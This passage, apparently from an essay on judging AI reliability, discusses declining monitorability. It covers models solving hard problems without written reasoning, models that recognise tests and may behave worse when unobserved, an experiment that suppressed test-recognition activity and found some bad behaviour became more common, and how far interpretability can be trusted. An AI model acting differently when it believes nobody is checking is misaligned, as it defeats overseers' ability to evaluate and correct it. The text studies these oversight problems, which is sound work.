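Written reasoning may also become less informative without any penalty. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, competition problems that would take a good student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A short chain of reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model has not worked out anything complicated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for tasks that take long reasoning.

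### Whether insight becomes necessary

The statistical arguments left one situation in which judging a model's reliability requires insight into how it works. This is when two models built in the same way agree in every test, and nobody can sample or imitate the conditions in which they would differ. The situation is rare with image classifiers but much more common with models that are good at recognising tests. Such a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested, and a tester can't create that condition by adding something to the test.

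Those who think insight is becoming necessary can also point out that the other kinds of evidence can all fail at once. Consistency checks can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, written reasoning can lose its value as evidence, and expert judges may be wrong more often than the model. If every outside indicator depends on how the model behaves in front of its judges, using more of them adds little independent evidence.

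Internal methods offer a way to estimate how much test recognition matters, which behavioural tests lack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and running the tests again. Some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. The experiment was an attempt to measure the difference between *r*ᵤ and *r*ₜ directly. Suppressing that activity might also disturb other things, but comparing the effect with that of random disturbances can partly rule this out.

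The opposing view is that insight is no more dependable here than behaviour. People learn to trust an interpretability method by trying it on models with known faults, then apply it to a model whose faults they don't know and which may be more capable than any of the others. The objection to computational reliabilism rules out this kind of inference from tested cases to untested ones. Anyone who accepts that objection for X-ray classifiers has to explain why interpretability tools are exempt. AISI is similarly cautious about overseeing models in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) calls many monitoring techniques new and their limits poorly understood.

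The two sides can partly agree, because the methods may fail for different reasons. A behavioural test that misses a certain fault 20 per cent of the time and an internal method that misses it 30 per cent of the time would both miss it only 6 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, as those of Hacking's two microscopes were. But if both methods depend on someone suspecting the fault, as the better interpretability methods often do, they will tend to miss the same faults.

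Insight into how a model works is harder to use when the model relies on patterns its overseers do not understand. When doctors read the pneumonia model and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk, they could tell that something was wrong because they knew that asthma is dangerous. But suppose a future classifier outperforms every radiologist, and its developers discover that it relies on a faint texture in the lungs that nobody had noticed. The texture could be a trace of the scanner's software or an early sign of the disease, and radiologists could not tell which by looking at it. They would have to go back to testing, by following patients or comparing scanners, although they would now know what to test.

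Test recognition does not raise that difficulty, because overseers don't need medical knowledge to see that a model shouldn't behave worse when it thinks nobody is checking. A reliable internal sign that a model recognises a test would be useful even to overseers who can't follow the rest of its work. To find out whether the sign is reliable, they would have to try it on models that they know behave differently in tests, and models that researchers have trained to recognise tests may not resemble those that do so on their own.
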